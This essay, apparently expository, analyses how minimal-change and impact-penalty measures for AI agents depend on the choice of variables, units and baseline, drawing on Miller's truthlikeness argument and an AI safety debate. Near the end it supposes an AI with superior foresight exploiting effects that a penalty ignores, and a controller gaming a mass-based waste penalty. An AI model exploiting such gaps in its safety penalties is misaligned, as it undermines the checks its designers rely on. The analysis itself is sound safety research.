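# Representation dependence of minimal-change and least-side-effect measures

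## What a minimal-change rule is and which choices it contains

Under a minimal-change rule, a problem solver chooses the adequate solution that alters the existing situation least. Under the related least-side-effect rule, it chooses the one with the fewest side effects, which are changes that the solution causes but the task does not require. Schedulers use such rules when they have to repair a timetable at short notice. Since the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have also tried to build them into artificial agents as a general precaution against damage that nobody thought to forbid.

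Such rules matter most when a task is underspecified, meaning that its wording admits several solutions that the person who set it (the task author) would not rank equally. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may not mention the vase in the room, but would not want it broken. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. If the shortest path runs through the vase, an agent that maximises such an objective has a reason to break it and none to go round. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when asked to clean it up.

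The obvious remedy is to write down the missing conditions. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, call this labour-intensive and brittle, and doubt that it would carry over from one setting to another. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, add that the list has to grow as the agent becomes more capable. A clause against killing people may be enough for a weak system, but a stronger one also needs clauses against imprisoning them, reducing their liberty, and so on. The solver could instead learn from feedback or observation what the author wants. The minimal-change rule is meant to make both efforts unnecessary, at least as a first line of defence.

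### Why a default without a model of the author is attractive

Part of the case for penalizing change is that people have already arranged their offices, homes and calendars to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make matters worse than better. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average for this reason. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point by describing the reward a designer would ideally write. One part of that reward covers the task and the other covers how to treat the surroundings. The second part is much harder to write because it has to cover everything that might happen outside the task. Where people have already shaped the surroundings to their liking, a penalty on large changes is a coarse approximation to that second part. The argument gives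 little support to preserving conditions that people have not chosen, such as a fire in a building.

A general solution to side effects might also save effort by serving many tasks at once. Amodei and colleagues observe, for example, that knocking over furniture is bad for both a painting robot and a cleaning robot. Researchers also hope that a low-impact objective is simpler to convey than the full range of human values. Naiff and Goel (2023), in the review *Low-impact agency*, illustrate the aim with a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate, and do nothing else. Researchers on low impact are trying to specify what "do nothing else" means.

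Alex Turner, who has proposed an impact measure himself, once gave a more strategic reason for wanting a measure to be value-agnostic, meaning that one can compute it without information about what people want. A penalty on impact is a safeguard in case attempts to teach an agent human values fail, and a penalty that relies on learned values would fail in the same case. He also worried that a measure that could reliably distinguish good changes from bad ones would already solve the whole problem, since one could simply have an agent maximise the good ones. Turner's list of requirements for a measure also included giving roughly the same result however one describes the world.

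Turner no longer endorses that list as a way of grading impact measures and refers readers to a later series of essays. This does not by itself refute the argument about shared failure. But the later series starts from a different view, on which the size of an impact depends on who is judging it. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, remarks that a traffic jam is a big event to commuters who are running late and hardly an event at all to everyone else.

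Deployed systems rarely use the rule on its own. OpenAI tells its assistant to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to err on the side of caution when acting for a user whose goals or values are unclear. In the same document, OpenAI also tells the assistant to consider the plausible unstated goals of the people concerned and to ask when in doubt. It lists purchases, emails, deleted files and wider access to data as examples of side effects, and includes, with some hesitation, the time and money spent generating text. The assistant therefore gets a caution rule together with a partial model of its user, and the list of side effects is part of that model.

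### The penalty formula

To turn "change as little as possible" into something that a machine can calculate, researchers usually start from three notions. A state is a description of the world at one moment, in terms of whichever variables the modeller has chosen: for the robot, perhaps its own position, the position of the box, and whether the vase is whole. An action leads from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward is a number that the agent receives for what it does, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. The rule then takes the form of a subtraction:

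total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state that the agent has reached, and the baseline b is the state or course of events to which s is compared. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s and b as a number. The weight λ, which is zero or greater, sets how much task reward is subtracted per unit of deviation. The term λ · d(s, b) is the impact penalty. Lindner and colleagues give the formula in essentially this form and note that it covers most proposals in the literature. Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier used the same structure, U = u − μR, with a cap on the task term u but none on the penalty R, so that no gain on the task could offset an unlimited impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also use this structure, with β for the weight.

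Krakovna and colleagues explain the purpose of the weight with two cases. A good penalty should stop an agent from breaking a vase on its path if it can avoid the vase by taking a little longer, but should let an agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the task requires it.

In the small test worlds of Leike and colleagues, an agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step. Suppose the same scoring applies here, and each broken object counts as one unit of deviation, penalized once. Going round the vase takes two extra steps, so the agent loses 2 points by going round and λ points by breaking the vase. It therefore goes round if λ is above 2. If an omelette is worth 50 points and needs three eggs, the penalty for making it is 3λ, so the agent cooks as long as λ is below about 16.7. Any weight between 2 and about 16.7 gives the wanted behaviour in both cases.

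The formula does not mark which changes the task required. The measure d counts broken eggs and broken vases in the same way, and the eggs get broken only because the reward for the omelette is large enough. The calculation also depends on counting a vase and an egg as one object each. If d had measured the mass or price of the debris instead, the range of suitable weights would have been different, and for some prices there might have been no suitable weight.

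Choosing λ is hard in practice. The agent still causes side effects if the weight is too small and becomes useless if it is too large. Lindner and colleagues describe the common procedure of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something, and warn that a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. But the weight does not affect which of two equally successful solutions counts as the smaller change. If A and B earn the same task reward, then for any λ above zero the agent prefers A exactly when d(A, b) is less than d(B, b), because λ multiplies both distances by the same amount.

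Lindner and colleagues give the example of a controller that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste the plant releases, relative to an idle plant. Of the several reactions that yield the product, one may release a small mass of mostly toxic waste and another a larger mass of harmless gas, and the penalty is then lower for the toxic one. If the penalty's weight λ is very high, the controller shuts the plant down, while a lower λ lets the plant run but risks the toxic reaction. No value of λ can fix this, because the problem comes from measuring waste by mass.

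What ranks the solutions, then, is a set of three choices that somebody has to make before the subtraction can begin.

The first is the choice of variables. Krakovna and colleagues divide a penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure, d. This division takes the states as given, and d can register only the differences that their description includes. Armstrong and Levinstein make the choice of description explicit. They propose to describe each possible world by the values of millions or billions of well-chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world, even if they differ in other ways. Some selection of this sort is unavoidable, since every action rearranges atoms and a description that registered all of them would make every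 action count as having a large impact. Amodei and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a spinning fan is either a constant feature of a room or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation and the distance. A variable for whether the fan is on stays the same while a variable for the angle of its blades keeps changing.

The next choice is the baseline, which may be the state the agent started in or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Changing the baseline can also change the answer.

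The remaining choice is the deviation measure. The simplest one, the Hamming distance, counts the variables on which two states differ. Another adds up the sizes of the differences. Others depend on which states the agent can still reach afterwards, rather than directly on which features changed.

None of these measures distinguishes bad changes from other changes, although the penalties based on them are meant to limit the bad ones. Negative side effects are a narrower class, and definitions of them tend to depend on what people value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a negative side effect as one that lowers the value still attainable under the true reward function, which the agent does not know. Amodei and colleagues likewise treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and remark that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that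 everyone likes.

### A timetable with two repairs

An invented example separates the three choices. A university scheduler is told to remove a timetable clash while changing as little as possible, and has two possible repairs. Repair A moves one lecture, which 120 students attend, by 4 hours. Repair B moves three seminars, with 10 students each, by 1 hour. Both repairs remove the clash completely, so the task reward is the same.

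| What the scheduler counts | Repair A | Repair B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons moved | 1 | 3 | A |
| Total hours shifted | 4 | 3 | B |
| Student timetable entries disturbed | 120 | 30 | B |

All three counts use the same baseline, the timetable before the repair. The first and second differ only in the deviation measure. Both take the lessons' starting times as variables, but the first counts how many changed and the second adds up by how much. The first and third differ only in their variables. Both use Hamming distance, but the first has one starting time per lesson and the third has one entry per student and lesson. Given the enrolment lists, anyone can work out either set of variables from the other, so the two descriptions contain the same information, yet switching between them changes which repair is minimal.

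Each count is also value-agnostic in Turner's sense. A clerk could calculate all three from the timetable and the enrolment lists without asking any students or lecturers what they prefer.

Real timetabling involves the same decisions, and not everyone makes them the same way. *Optimal minimal-perturbation university timetabling with faculty preferences* (2020) responds to late changes in the courses on offer by seeking a new schedule that minimises "in some sense" the number of course swaps. Meier, Stidsen and colleagues (2026) define their measure more precisely in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters*. They worked with planners at a campus of the Technical University of Munich, where the teaching week has 30 two-hour periods. For selected courses, they record the previous year's periods and count each session outside those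 periods as one "perturbation". Moving a session to the next period counts as much as moving it from Monday to Friday, regardless of the size of the course. They don't count changes to courses for which nobody requested continuity, or room changes, which they judge to be typically not critical.

Elsewhere a change of room may matter a good deal. *Robustness Approaches for the Examination Timetabling Problem under Data Uncertainty* (2023) reports the effect of recalculating room assignments in exam timeslots that a disturbance had upset. In one scenario, the average number of unusable timeslots fell from about 8.1 to 1.3. The paper cautions that such a recalculation can alter the rooms quite drastically and so make the result less acceptable to teaching staff. The value of the program's objective function did not change, so it did not reflect room changes that might have mattered to an examiner.

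Meier and colleagues call weighing the wishes of lecturers against those of students "a normative problem" and more than a modelling choice, and they keep the two groups' objectives separate so that planners can see the trade-off. Their remark concerns the quality of the timetable, such as free evenings and overlapping courses, not the count of perturbations. But the invented case suggests that the count raises the same problem. If each lesson has its own teacher, "lessons moved" is also the number of teachers whose week changes, which is one under A and three under B, while the third row of the table counts disruption to students. A scheduler who picks the first row therefore favours the teachers, even if unintentionally.

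A minimal-change rule may well still rely on a view of what the task author cares about. Suppose the scheduling office's database has one row per lesson because the software supplier built it that way, and the office's program minimises the number of altered rows. The program will choose repair A, and 120 students will have to rearrange an afternoon, though nobody in the office compared their afternoon with three teachers' mornings. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* recounts a long-standing complaint from sceptics about measurement, that numbers can conceal value judgments and give power to technical experts. Here the technical expert may be a database designer who never saw the university. If choosing what to count also meant choosing whose inconvenience matters, the rule has taken its view of what the task author cares about from the person who laid out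 the table.

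## The formal case that distance depends on description

Counting by lesson and counting by student gave opposite answers in the timetable example, although both descriptions held the same information. In 1974, the philosopher of science David Miller published an argument against expecting better variables or a cleverer formula to give an answer that does not depend on the description. He was writing about scientific theories, but the formal problem is the same.

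### Miller's weather example

Many philosophers think science advances through a series of theories that all turn out to be false. That is progress only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates the idea with the number of planets. There are eight, so nine is wrong, but much closer to the truth than nine billion. Karl Popper tried to define closeness by comparing the true and false consequences of theories. Miller and Pavel Tichý showed independently that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Tichý proposed instead to compare possible states of the world by counting the basic traits on which they agree. For traits that are either present or absent, this amounts to the Hamming distance.

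Tichý's example has three variables, hot, rainy and windy, and therefore eight possible states. Suppose the actual state is hot, rainy and windy. The state "not hot, rainy, windy" differs from the actual state on one variable, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" differs on three.

Miller then introduced two new words. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Someone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can recover the original description, because it is rainy exactly when "hot" and "Minnesotan" are both true or both false, and windy exactly when "hot" and "Arizonan" are both true or both false. The new variables are therefore a redescription, meaning a one-to-one translation of the original ones.

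In these variables the actual state is "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan". The state "not hot, rainy, windy" becomes "not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", at distance 3 from the actual state. The state "not hot, not rainy, not windy" becomes "not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan", at distance 1.

The example becomes a minimal-change problem if a solver can control the weather and must make it not hot. Four states would be enough for this problem.

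| Adequate state (not hot, and …) | Distance in hot, rainy, windy | Distance in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| rainy, not windy | 2 | 2 |
| not rainy, windy | 2 | 2 |
| not rainy, not windy | 3 | 1 |

A solver that counts changes in the original variables leaves the rain and wind alone, while one that counts changes in the new variables stops both, which is the largest change as measured in the original variables.

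"Minnesotan" is a compound of two simpler conditions only for someone who starts with the original words. A person who had learned the new words first would have to define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and could call that a compound too. The definitions are exactly symmetrical, so any fault in the new variables must be something other than a logical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the objection that "Minnesotan" is a compound as refuted.

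Such variables also occur outside philosophers' examples. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on exactly when both switches point the same way. Both switches are up, and someone asks for the lower one to be down. The solver can flip the lower switch alone or flip both. If the variables are the two switches, flipping the lower one alone is the smaller change, because it changes one variable and flipping both changes two. If the variables are the lower switch and the lamp, flipping both switches is the smaller change, because the lamp stays on and only one variable changes, while flipping the lower switch alone changes two. Either pair of variables determines the whole state, and both are ordinary ways to describe a staircase.

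### Units and scales

When variables take numerical values, the choice of units can also affect which change counts as smaller. Suppose one solution moves an object by 2 metres, another warms it by 5 degrees, and the deviation measure adds up the sizes of the differences. The deviations are 2 and 5, so moving the object is the smaller change. If the designer records positions in centimetres, the deviations are 200 and 5, so warming it is the smaller change.

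The sum treats one unit of length as equivalent to one degree, but physics doesn't determine how lengths and degrees should be compared. A designer can add weights to the formula and adjust them whenever the units change, so that the answer stays the same. Setting the weights still requires someone to decide how many degrees are equivalent to a metre.

Dividing each difference by the variable's usual range removes the units, but the designer still has to choose which record of past variation sets that range. If objects in a kitchen usually move within a range of 4 metres and temperatures vary by 20 degrees, a 2-metre move has a deviation of 0.5 and a 5-degree warming has a deviation of 0.25. In a cold store of the same size where the temperature varies by 1 degree, the deviations are 0.5 and 5, so the order reverses. Relying on past variation may be sensible, but it is an additional input.

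Even with a single variable, the choice of scale can determine which change is smaller. A loudspeaker plays at 10 watts, and two ways of fixing a fault would leave it at 5 watts or at 16. In watts, the changes are 5 and 6, so the first repair changes the power less. In decibels, a logarithmic scale that sound engineers use, they are about 3 and 2, so the second repair changes it less.

Hamming distance avoids these problems by ignoring the size of differences, as the count of moved lessons did. It depends only on whether values are equal, and a change of units never makes two equal values unequal.

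### Why no better formula will help

These examples show that some familiar measures depend on the description, but it takes a short proof to show that all do.

Let there be n states, and let d(s, t) be the distance between states s and t, calculated from their descriptions. Since a redescription is one-to-one, it can work as a permutation, in which each state takes over the description that some state had before. Miller's redescription is of this kind. With yes and no as values, it leaves the entries of the four hot states as they were. Among the others, "rainy, windy" trades entries with "not rainy, not windy", and the two mixed states trade with each other. To require that no redescription affects the distance is to require that

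d(s, t) = d(π(s), π(t))

for every permutation π of the states and every pair s, t.

For any two pairs of distinct states, (s, t) and (u, v), some permutation sends s to u and t to v, because the remaining n − 2 states can be matched in any order. The requirement then gives d(s, t) = d(u, v), so all pairs of distinct states must be the same distance apart. A state is at distance 0 from itself. Apart from the choice of unit, this leaves only the drastic distance, which is 0 between identical states and 1 between different ones.

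The eight weather states have 8! = 40,320 permutations. Only 48 of these preserve all Hamming distances, namely those that reorder the three variables, swap yes and no for some of them, or do both. The same eight states can therefore have 40,320 / 48 = 840 different Hamming distance functions, and Miller's example uses two of them.

Redescription can change the ranking of solutions as well as their numerical distances from the baseline. Suppose that solution A is closer to the baseline than solution B. A redescription that swaps A and B and leaves every other state alone, including the baseline, puts B closer. So any measure that ranks one solution strictly above another will rank them the other way under some redescription.

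The drastic distance avoids dependence on description only because it does not rank solutions. The penalty formula gives every outcome that differs from the baseline the same penalty, λ. Both timetable repairs receive this penalty, and so would scrapping the timetable and starting again. The measure only distinguishes some change from no change, which does not help when the task requires a change.

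Distance also depends on how finely the representation divides the world into states. If no variable records whether a vase is broken, two states that differ only in that respect are at distance 0. Merging or splitting states is not strictly a redescription, because the translation is no longer one-to-one, but a designer still has to choose how finely to divide the world.

| Change to the description | Hamming distance | Sum of differences | Drastic distance |
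|---|---|---|---|
| Rename or reorder the variables | Same | Same | Same |
| Change the units of one variable | Same | Can change | Same |
| Replace variables by combinations of them | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Merge or split states | Can change | Can change | Can change |

In early work, Turner required an impact measure to give roughly the same result however one describes the world. Among measures that compare states alone, only the useless measure meets this requirement for all redescriptions. For these measures, the requirement is reasonable only if someone specifies a narrower class of redescriptions to which it applies.

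### Counting every property

Measuring the similarity of two states by counting all the properties they share, simple or compound, does not avoid the choice of variables either. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969, in a result known as the ugly duckling theorem.

If a property is treated as the class of objects that have it, n objects have 2^n possible properties. A class that contains two given objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so 2^(n−2) classes contain both. By the same reasoning, 2^(n−2) classes contain neither. Any two objects therefore agree on exactly half of all properties and differ on the other half, so a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

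The eight weather states define 256 properties. Any two states share 64 of them, both lack another 64, and differ on the remaining 128. The Hamming distance over all properties is therefore 128 for every pair of distinct states, which is the drastic distance multiplied by 128. Some pairs can be closer than others only if the measure gives some properties more weight or omits some.

### The same problem in logic and probability

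The same difficulty arises in belief revision, the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. In *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta, 1999), the agent keeps whichever states compatible with the new information are closest to the states it previously thought possible. The paper takes the distance as given, and mentions Hamming distance and drastic distance as examples. In the finite case, revision by any distance that is 0 only between identical states satisfies the field's standard rationality postulates, so the postulates do not determine which distance to use.

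Suppose an agent believes that it is hot, rainy and windy, and learns that it is not hot. With Hamming distance in the original variables, the agent still believes that it is rainy and windy. With Hamming distance in Miller's variables, the agent concludes that it is neither rainy nor windy. With the drastic distance, all four states without heat are equally close, so the agent no longer has any opinion about rain or wind.

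In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind examined how well revision methods withstand such translations. They define language independence as robustness under translation of the logic's symbols, and argue for studying restricted types of translation separately. They found that not all rational revision methods have even the most basic nontrivial form of language independence. Methods based on Hamming distance do have it, but are less robust than those based on drastic distance. The results also hold for belief merging, which combines the beliefs of several sources.

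This is some evidence in favor of Hamming distance that the permutation proof alone does not provide. A measure can fail under some translations and still be stable under others that a user is more likely to make. For example, every Hamming distance stays the same if "rainy" is replaced by "dry" throughout, but not if it is replaced by "Minnesotan". But the ordering that Marquis and Schwind found also fits the proof, since an agent using the more robust distance gives up more of its old beliefs.

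A similar result holds for probabilities inferred from incomplete information. Suppose we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. The principle of maximum entropy, a standard rule that spreads probability as evenly as the information allows, gives a probability of 1/2 that it is. Now let "colourful" mean "red, blue or green", with a separate yes-or-no variable for each colour. Seven of the eight combinations include at least one colour, so the same rule gives 7/8. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, use this example to ask whether only maximum entropy has this fault or other rules share it.

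Halpern and Koller consider two versions of independence from the representation. The stricter one, robustness, requires that adding a statement that links the old vocabulary to a new one not affect any conclusion stated in the old vocabulary, provided the statement gives no logical information about the old vocabulary. They prove that, under mild conditions, a robust procedure can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows by logic. It can at most sharpen a probability's bounds from "between 0 and 1 inclusive" to "strictly between 0 and 1".

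The other version requires only that conclusions still hold after translation from one representation to another, as when heights in feet become heights in metres. The translation may refine the states, as in the colour example, but must preserve logical relations. The result for this version is weaker. If the starting information consists only of certainties, the procedure can again conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically. If it includes probabilities, there are exceptions, such as a procedure that concludes that a probability is at least 1/3 whenever it is given that the probability is at least 1/4. Halpern and Koller had earlier claimed a stronger theorem, which they withdrew after Jaeger showed that it was wrong. They also prove that no procedure with this kind of representation independence can assume by default that unrelated facts are probabilistically independent,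 the assumption that lets ordinary reasoning ignore irrelevant information.

These theorems concern probabilistic inference rather than distances, so they don't directly add to the permutation proof, but the limitation is similar. A procedure whose results don't depend on the choice of representation loses much of its usefulness, whether it infers probabilities or picks the smallest change. Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language carries a great deal of information, and they recommend invariance under a limited class of translations. For example, someone may be willing to translate "colourful" into "red, blue or green" but not "red" into "sparrow".

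### Are some variables privileged?

Miller's critics dispute what his arithmetic shows, though they have not found a mistake in it. Some deny that the two vocabularies are equally good.

On this view, "hot" and "rainy" pick out real features of the world, while "Minnesotan" is artificial. Philosophers who think that only some predicates correspond to genuine properties have a principled basis for this distinction. One of them, David Armstrong, thought it was up to developed science to discover which predicates do. If he is right, the permutation proof sets too strict a requirement, because most of the 40,320 permutations would lead to variables that nobody should use.

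A problem with this reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that one may not know which variables are the genuine ones. Suppose all one learns is that it is rainy. If "hot, rainy, windy" is the right vocabulary, then "not hot, rainy, windy" is certain to be closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, windy", because the two differ only about rain. If Miller's vocabulary is the right one, the first description can be farther from the truth. When it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, the first is at distance 3 and the second at distance 2.

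One could assign a probability to each candidate vocabulary and average the distances, but this helps only if the probabilities differ. Averaging the 840 Hamming distances with equal weights gives 12/7 for every pair of distinct weather states, which is the drastic distance again. Evidence about which features enter into causal relations, for instance, could supply unequal weights.

A minimal-change rule also faces the problem that Armstrong's genuine properties are most likely those of fundamental physics, and almost every action counts as a vast change when described at that level. A solver needs everyday variables, like furniture and appointments. Peter Gärdenfors has proposed that natural concepts correspond to regions without gaps in a space of qualities, so that anything between two members of a region also belongs to it. In the space built from hot, rainy and windy, "rainy" passes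 this test and "Minnesotan" fails. In the space built from Miller's variables, the results are reversed. Gärdenfors supports his proposal with linguistic and psychological evidence, which could single out one space on the basis of how people perceive and classify things.

Discarding artificial variables works less well as a reply to the staircase example than to the weather example, because switches and lamps are equally real and people have words for both. Two pairs of natural variables remain, and which change is smallest depends on which pair is used.

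### Is the demand for invariance a mistake?

Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies are translations of each other. In the original space, "hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbours because they differ on one variable, but their supposed translations differ on all three. If a state's identity depends partly on which states are its neighbours, then at least one of the translations must be wrong, and Miller has compared distances between different states.

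This makes the identity of a possible state depend on its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the consequences would be radical. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic, or with mass and momentum, and on Tichý's view these may not be the same theory. Two groups of researchers could study the same weather and make corresponding conjectures that lie at different distances from the truth, with no common basis for comparing them.

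In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Jiří Raclavský, who defends Tichý, considers the obvious objection that the same air moves and the same drops fall in either vocabulary. He answers that possible worlds are ways of conceiving reality, not reality itself. That may be right for theories, but a solver acts on the real staircase. Flipping both switches leaves the staircase in one physical condition under either description, and calling the two descriptions different possibilities does not help the solver decide whether to flip them.

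Raclavský also replies, more generally, that Miller should never have demanded invariance. Nobody expects a distance to be the same number in metres as in yards. Likewise, he argues, closeness to the truth is relative to a system of concepts, so a statement of closeness is incomplete unless it specifies the system. He cites a related argument by Barnes that beliefs in the two vocabularies differ even when they are logically equivalent, but he lists Barnes's later work on Miller's side.

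The analogy with converting metres to yards is limited. That conversion changes every length by the same factor, so the longer of two tables stays longer, whereas Miller's translation reverses the order. When a critic complained that the analogy did not capture the whole argument, Raclavský replied in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated* that he meant it only to show that one must state the units before comparing numbers.

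Miller still argued that translating a theory does not change whether it is true, so it should not change judgments of how close the theory is to the truth either. He replied to Tichý's denial of translation that the same proposition "can be associated with many distinct bases". If he is right, a state is not tied to the variables that someone first used to describe it.

Like Tichý and Graham Oddie before him, Raclavský then accuses Miller of equivocating. If "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are independent basic concepts, the distances are as Miller calculates them, but nothing justifies the translation. If they are defined in terms of heat, rain and wind, the translation is sound, but one should convert everything back to those basic concepts before counting, and then no distance changes.

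The charge has some force as a defence of Tichý's method, because it gives a definite rule, which is to fix the basic concepts first. But the rule doesn't determine which concepts are basic. Raclavský acknowledges in a footnote that in another system hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan are basic and rain and wind are defined, but he mostly sets that system aside. His own method gives the opposite ranking in that system, and he also holds that no conceptual system is absolutely privileged.

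The relativist reply accepts that distance depends on the choice of variables and makes this explicit by writing the distance as d(s, b, V), where V is the set of variables. This function is consistent and objective, and anyone who knows V will calculate the same value. But a minimal-change rule does not specify V, so someone has to choose it. If that choice is unrestricted, any adequate solution that differs from the baseline can be a closest one.

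### What the proof does not cover

This argument applies to measures that use only the states themselves. The proof requires that any two states can be exchanged, which is valid only if nothing but their descriptions distinguishes them. In the real world, states also differ in other ways, since some changes are easy to undo and others are not.

Gabbay and Schlechta (2018), in *Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems*, give an example where this matters. The light and the freezer in a house are both on. Later the light is off, and the question is whether the freezer is still running. If someone switched off the light, only one variable has changed. If the power has failed, the light, the freezer and the power supply have all changed. Switching off the light is therefore the smaller change when measured by the number of variables. But if the house is empty and there is a violent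 thunderstorm, a power failure is more likely, and both appliances will come on again once the power is back.

A distance can take such facts into account. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a distance used for reasoning about actions might represent how difficult or unexpected a transition is. This distance can differ between the two directions, since breaking a vase is much easier than restoring it.

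Suppose a vase can be in place, moved or broken. Someone can move it and put it back, or break it from either position, but cannot mend it. Of the six permutations of these states, only the identity and the swap of "in place" with "moved" preserve the possible transitions. Since neither exchanges "moved" with "broken", a measure that takes transitions into account, as some impact penalties do, can rank moving the vase as a smaller change than breaking it. That ranking holds under every redescription that carries the transitions along with the states.

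Laws of change remove many symmetries in this way, but not all. If two vases are equally easy to break and neither can be mended, exchanging them leaves the set of possible transitions unchanged. A measure that relies only on the transitions must therefore count breaking either one as an equally large change, even if one is an heirloom and the other has little value.

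## The view that choosing a representation means deciding what matters

A designer who wants an agent to take more care with an heirloom than with a cheap vase has to build information about the owner into the measure. Some researchers think any useful measure of change needs this kind of information. In their view, choosing the variables already involves judging what the task author cares about, and the minimal-change rule only moves that judgment to an earlier stage, where it is harder to notice.

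### Three requirements that may conflict

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a precise version of this claim in a discussion of Turner's proposed impact measure. Shah believes that no impact measure can meet all three requirements people have for one: that it be objective, meaning independent of anyone's values; that it be safe, meaning it rules out every catastrophic plan; and that it leave the agent able to do something useful.

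It is easy to be objective and safe if usefulness doesn't matter. Shah's example was a fixed penalty of 1.01 on every action, which in that setting was enough to stop the agent from doing anything. He pointed out that this penalty met all of Turner's published requirements except that a measure should correspond to a natural concept. He half-seriously suggested that it met that one too, since "anything other than inaction has an impact" is a natural enough idea. His penalty is in effect the drastic distance with a large weight.

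The permutation proof therefore supports only part of Shah's claim. The proof concerns invariance under every redescription, which is a stronger requirement than Shah's objectivity. For example, the mass of a factory's waste depends on a choice of variables, but a technician can weigh the waste without knowing what anybody wants. The proof leaves open whether some fixed list of such variables would be both safe and useful.

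Shah thinks not, because how much an act changes the world and how good or bad it is seem to him fairly different things. He tentatively suggested that if someone asked for the design of a robot to care for elderly people, Turner's measure would either block the design or let through some plan that ends in catastrophe. He said he had not proved the general claim, or even argued for it strongly enough that everyone should accept it. Turner replied that it is hard to distinguish "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". Shah then restated his claim as a requirement that anyone who proposes an impact measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

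### Filan's argument from physical change

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar position from physics. A computer that does something important gives off heat, which changes the positions and speeds of the surrounding air molecules. Weather amplifies small differences, so this eventually changes the weather. People also wait for a program to finish, or drive at a different time because the computer has changed the flow of traffic, so they meet different people and have different children. In a full physical description, any plan that involves running the computer makes a very large change to the future.

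A measure based on that description would be useless, because breaking a vase and walking around it would count as about equally large changes. A useful measure has to ignore most differences, and somebody has to decide which. Filan suspects that the representation would need to be very close to the one people use when they judge how good a world is. To find it, designers would need the kind of human input needed for value learning, which trains an agent to infer what people want. With that input, they could have the agent pursue what people want and do without an impact measure. Filan calls this an impression rather than a belief, and says he can't quite convince himself that no good method exists.

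The weak step is the one from "ignore most differences" to "use a representation close to human values". Someone replying to Filan pointed out that people's own descriptions of the world also distinguish a future in which one child is born from a future in which another is. But people can't foresee that taking a different road to work will lead to one birth instead of the other. On this account, people ignore such effects in everyday judgments of impact because nobody can predict them, and a human-like list of variables would not remove them. A designer could copy this ignorance by measuring impact with a deliberately weak predictive model, which requires no information about values.

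That remedy has problems too. An AI system with better foresight than people might cause such effects on purpose, and if the penalty ignored them, it could use them to exert influence. Lindner and colleagues also argue against limiting an agent's ability to predict, since it needs that ability to avoid side effects. They doubt that coarse variables would help much either, because small disturbances can grow until they affect coarse variables such as the weather, and an advanced system might replace its variables with finer ones to predict better.

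### A bucket, a factory and a hurricane

Filan's argument leaves open whether the choice of what to ignore has to follow human concerns. Three examples bear on this more directly.

In an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Krakovna described an example that she credits to Stuart Armstrong. A robot following its path would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they may care a good deal if it is special in some way. Krakovna was not sure how much she liked the example, but she agreed with Shah that a measure with no information about preferences probably can't be useful.

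Suppose the water came from a spring that the owner's late mother used to visit, and is chemically much like tap water. After the accident, the robot refills the bucket from the pool and puts it back. The robot has completely undone its change if the variable is whether the bucket is full, but it can never do so if the variable is which water the bucket holds.

A designer can't use the finer variable everywhere, even though it looks safer, because a robot that had to keep track of the water in every glass and puddle could hardly mop a floor. To protect the bucket and still get the floor mopped, the designer has to describe the water in the bucket finely and the water on the floor coarsely. That choice depends on the owner's attachment to the water in the bucket, not on the physics.

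The chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste illustrates Shah's conflict. Suppose production is worth 100 points, and the controller can run a reaction that produces 1 tonne of mostly toxic waste or one that produces 10 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ points per tonne, the toxic reaction earns 100 − λ and the harmless one 100 − 10λ. The controller picks the toxic reaction for any λ between 0 and 100 and shuts the plant down above that, so this penalty can be objective and useful, or objective and safe, but not all three. If the penalty applies only to toxic mass, the controller picks the harmless reaction for every λ above zero.

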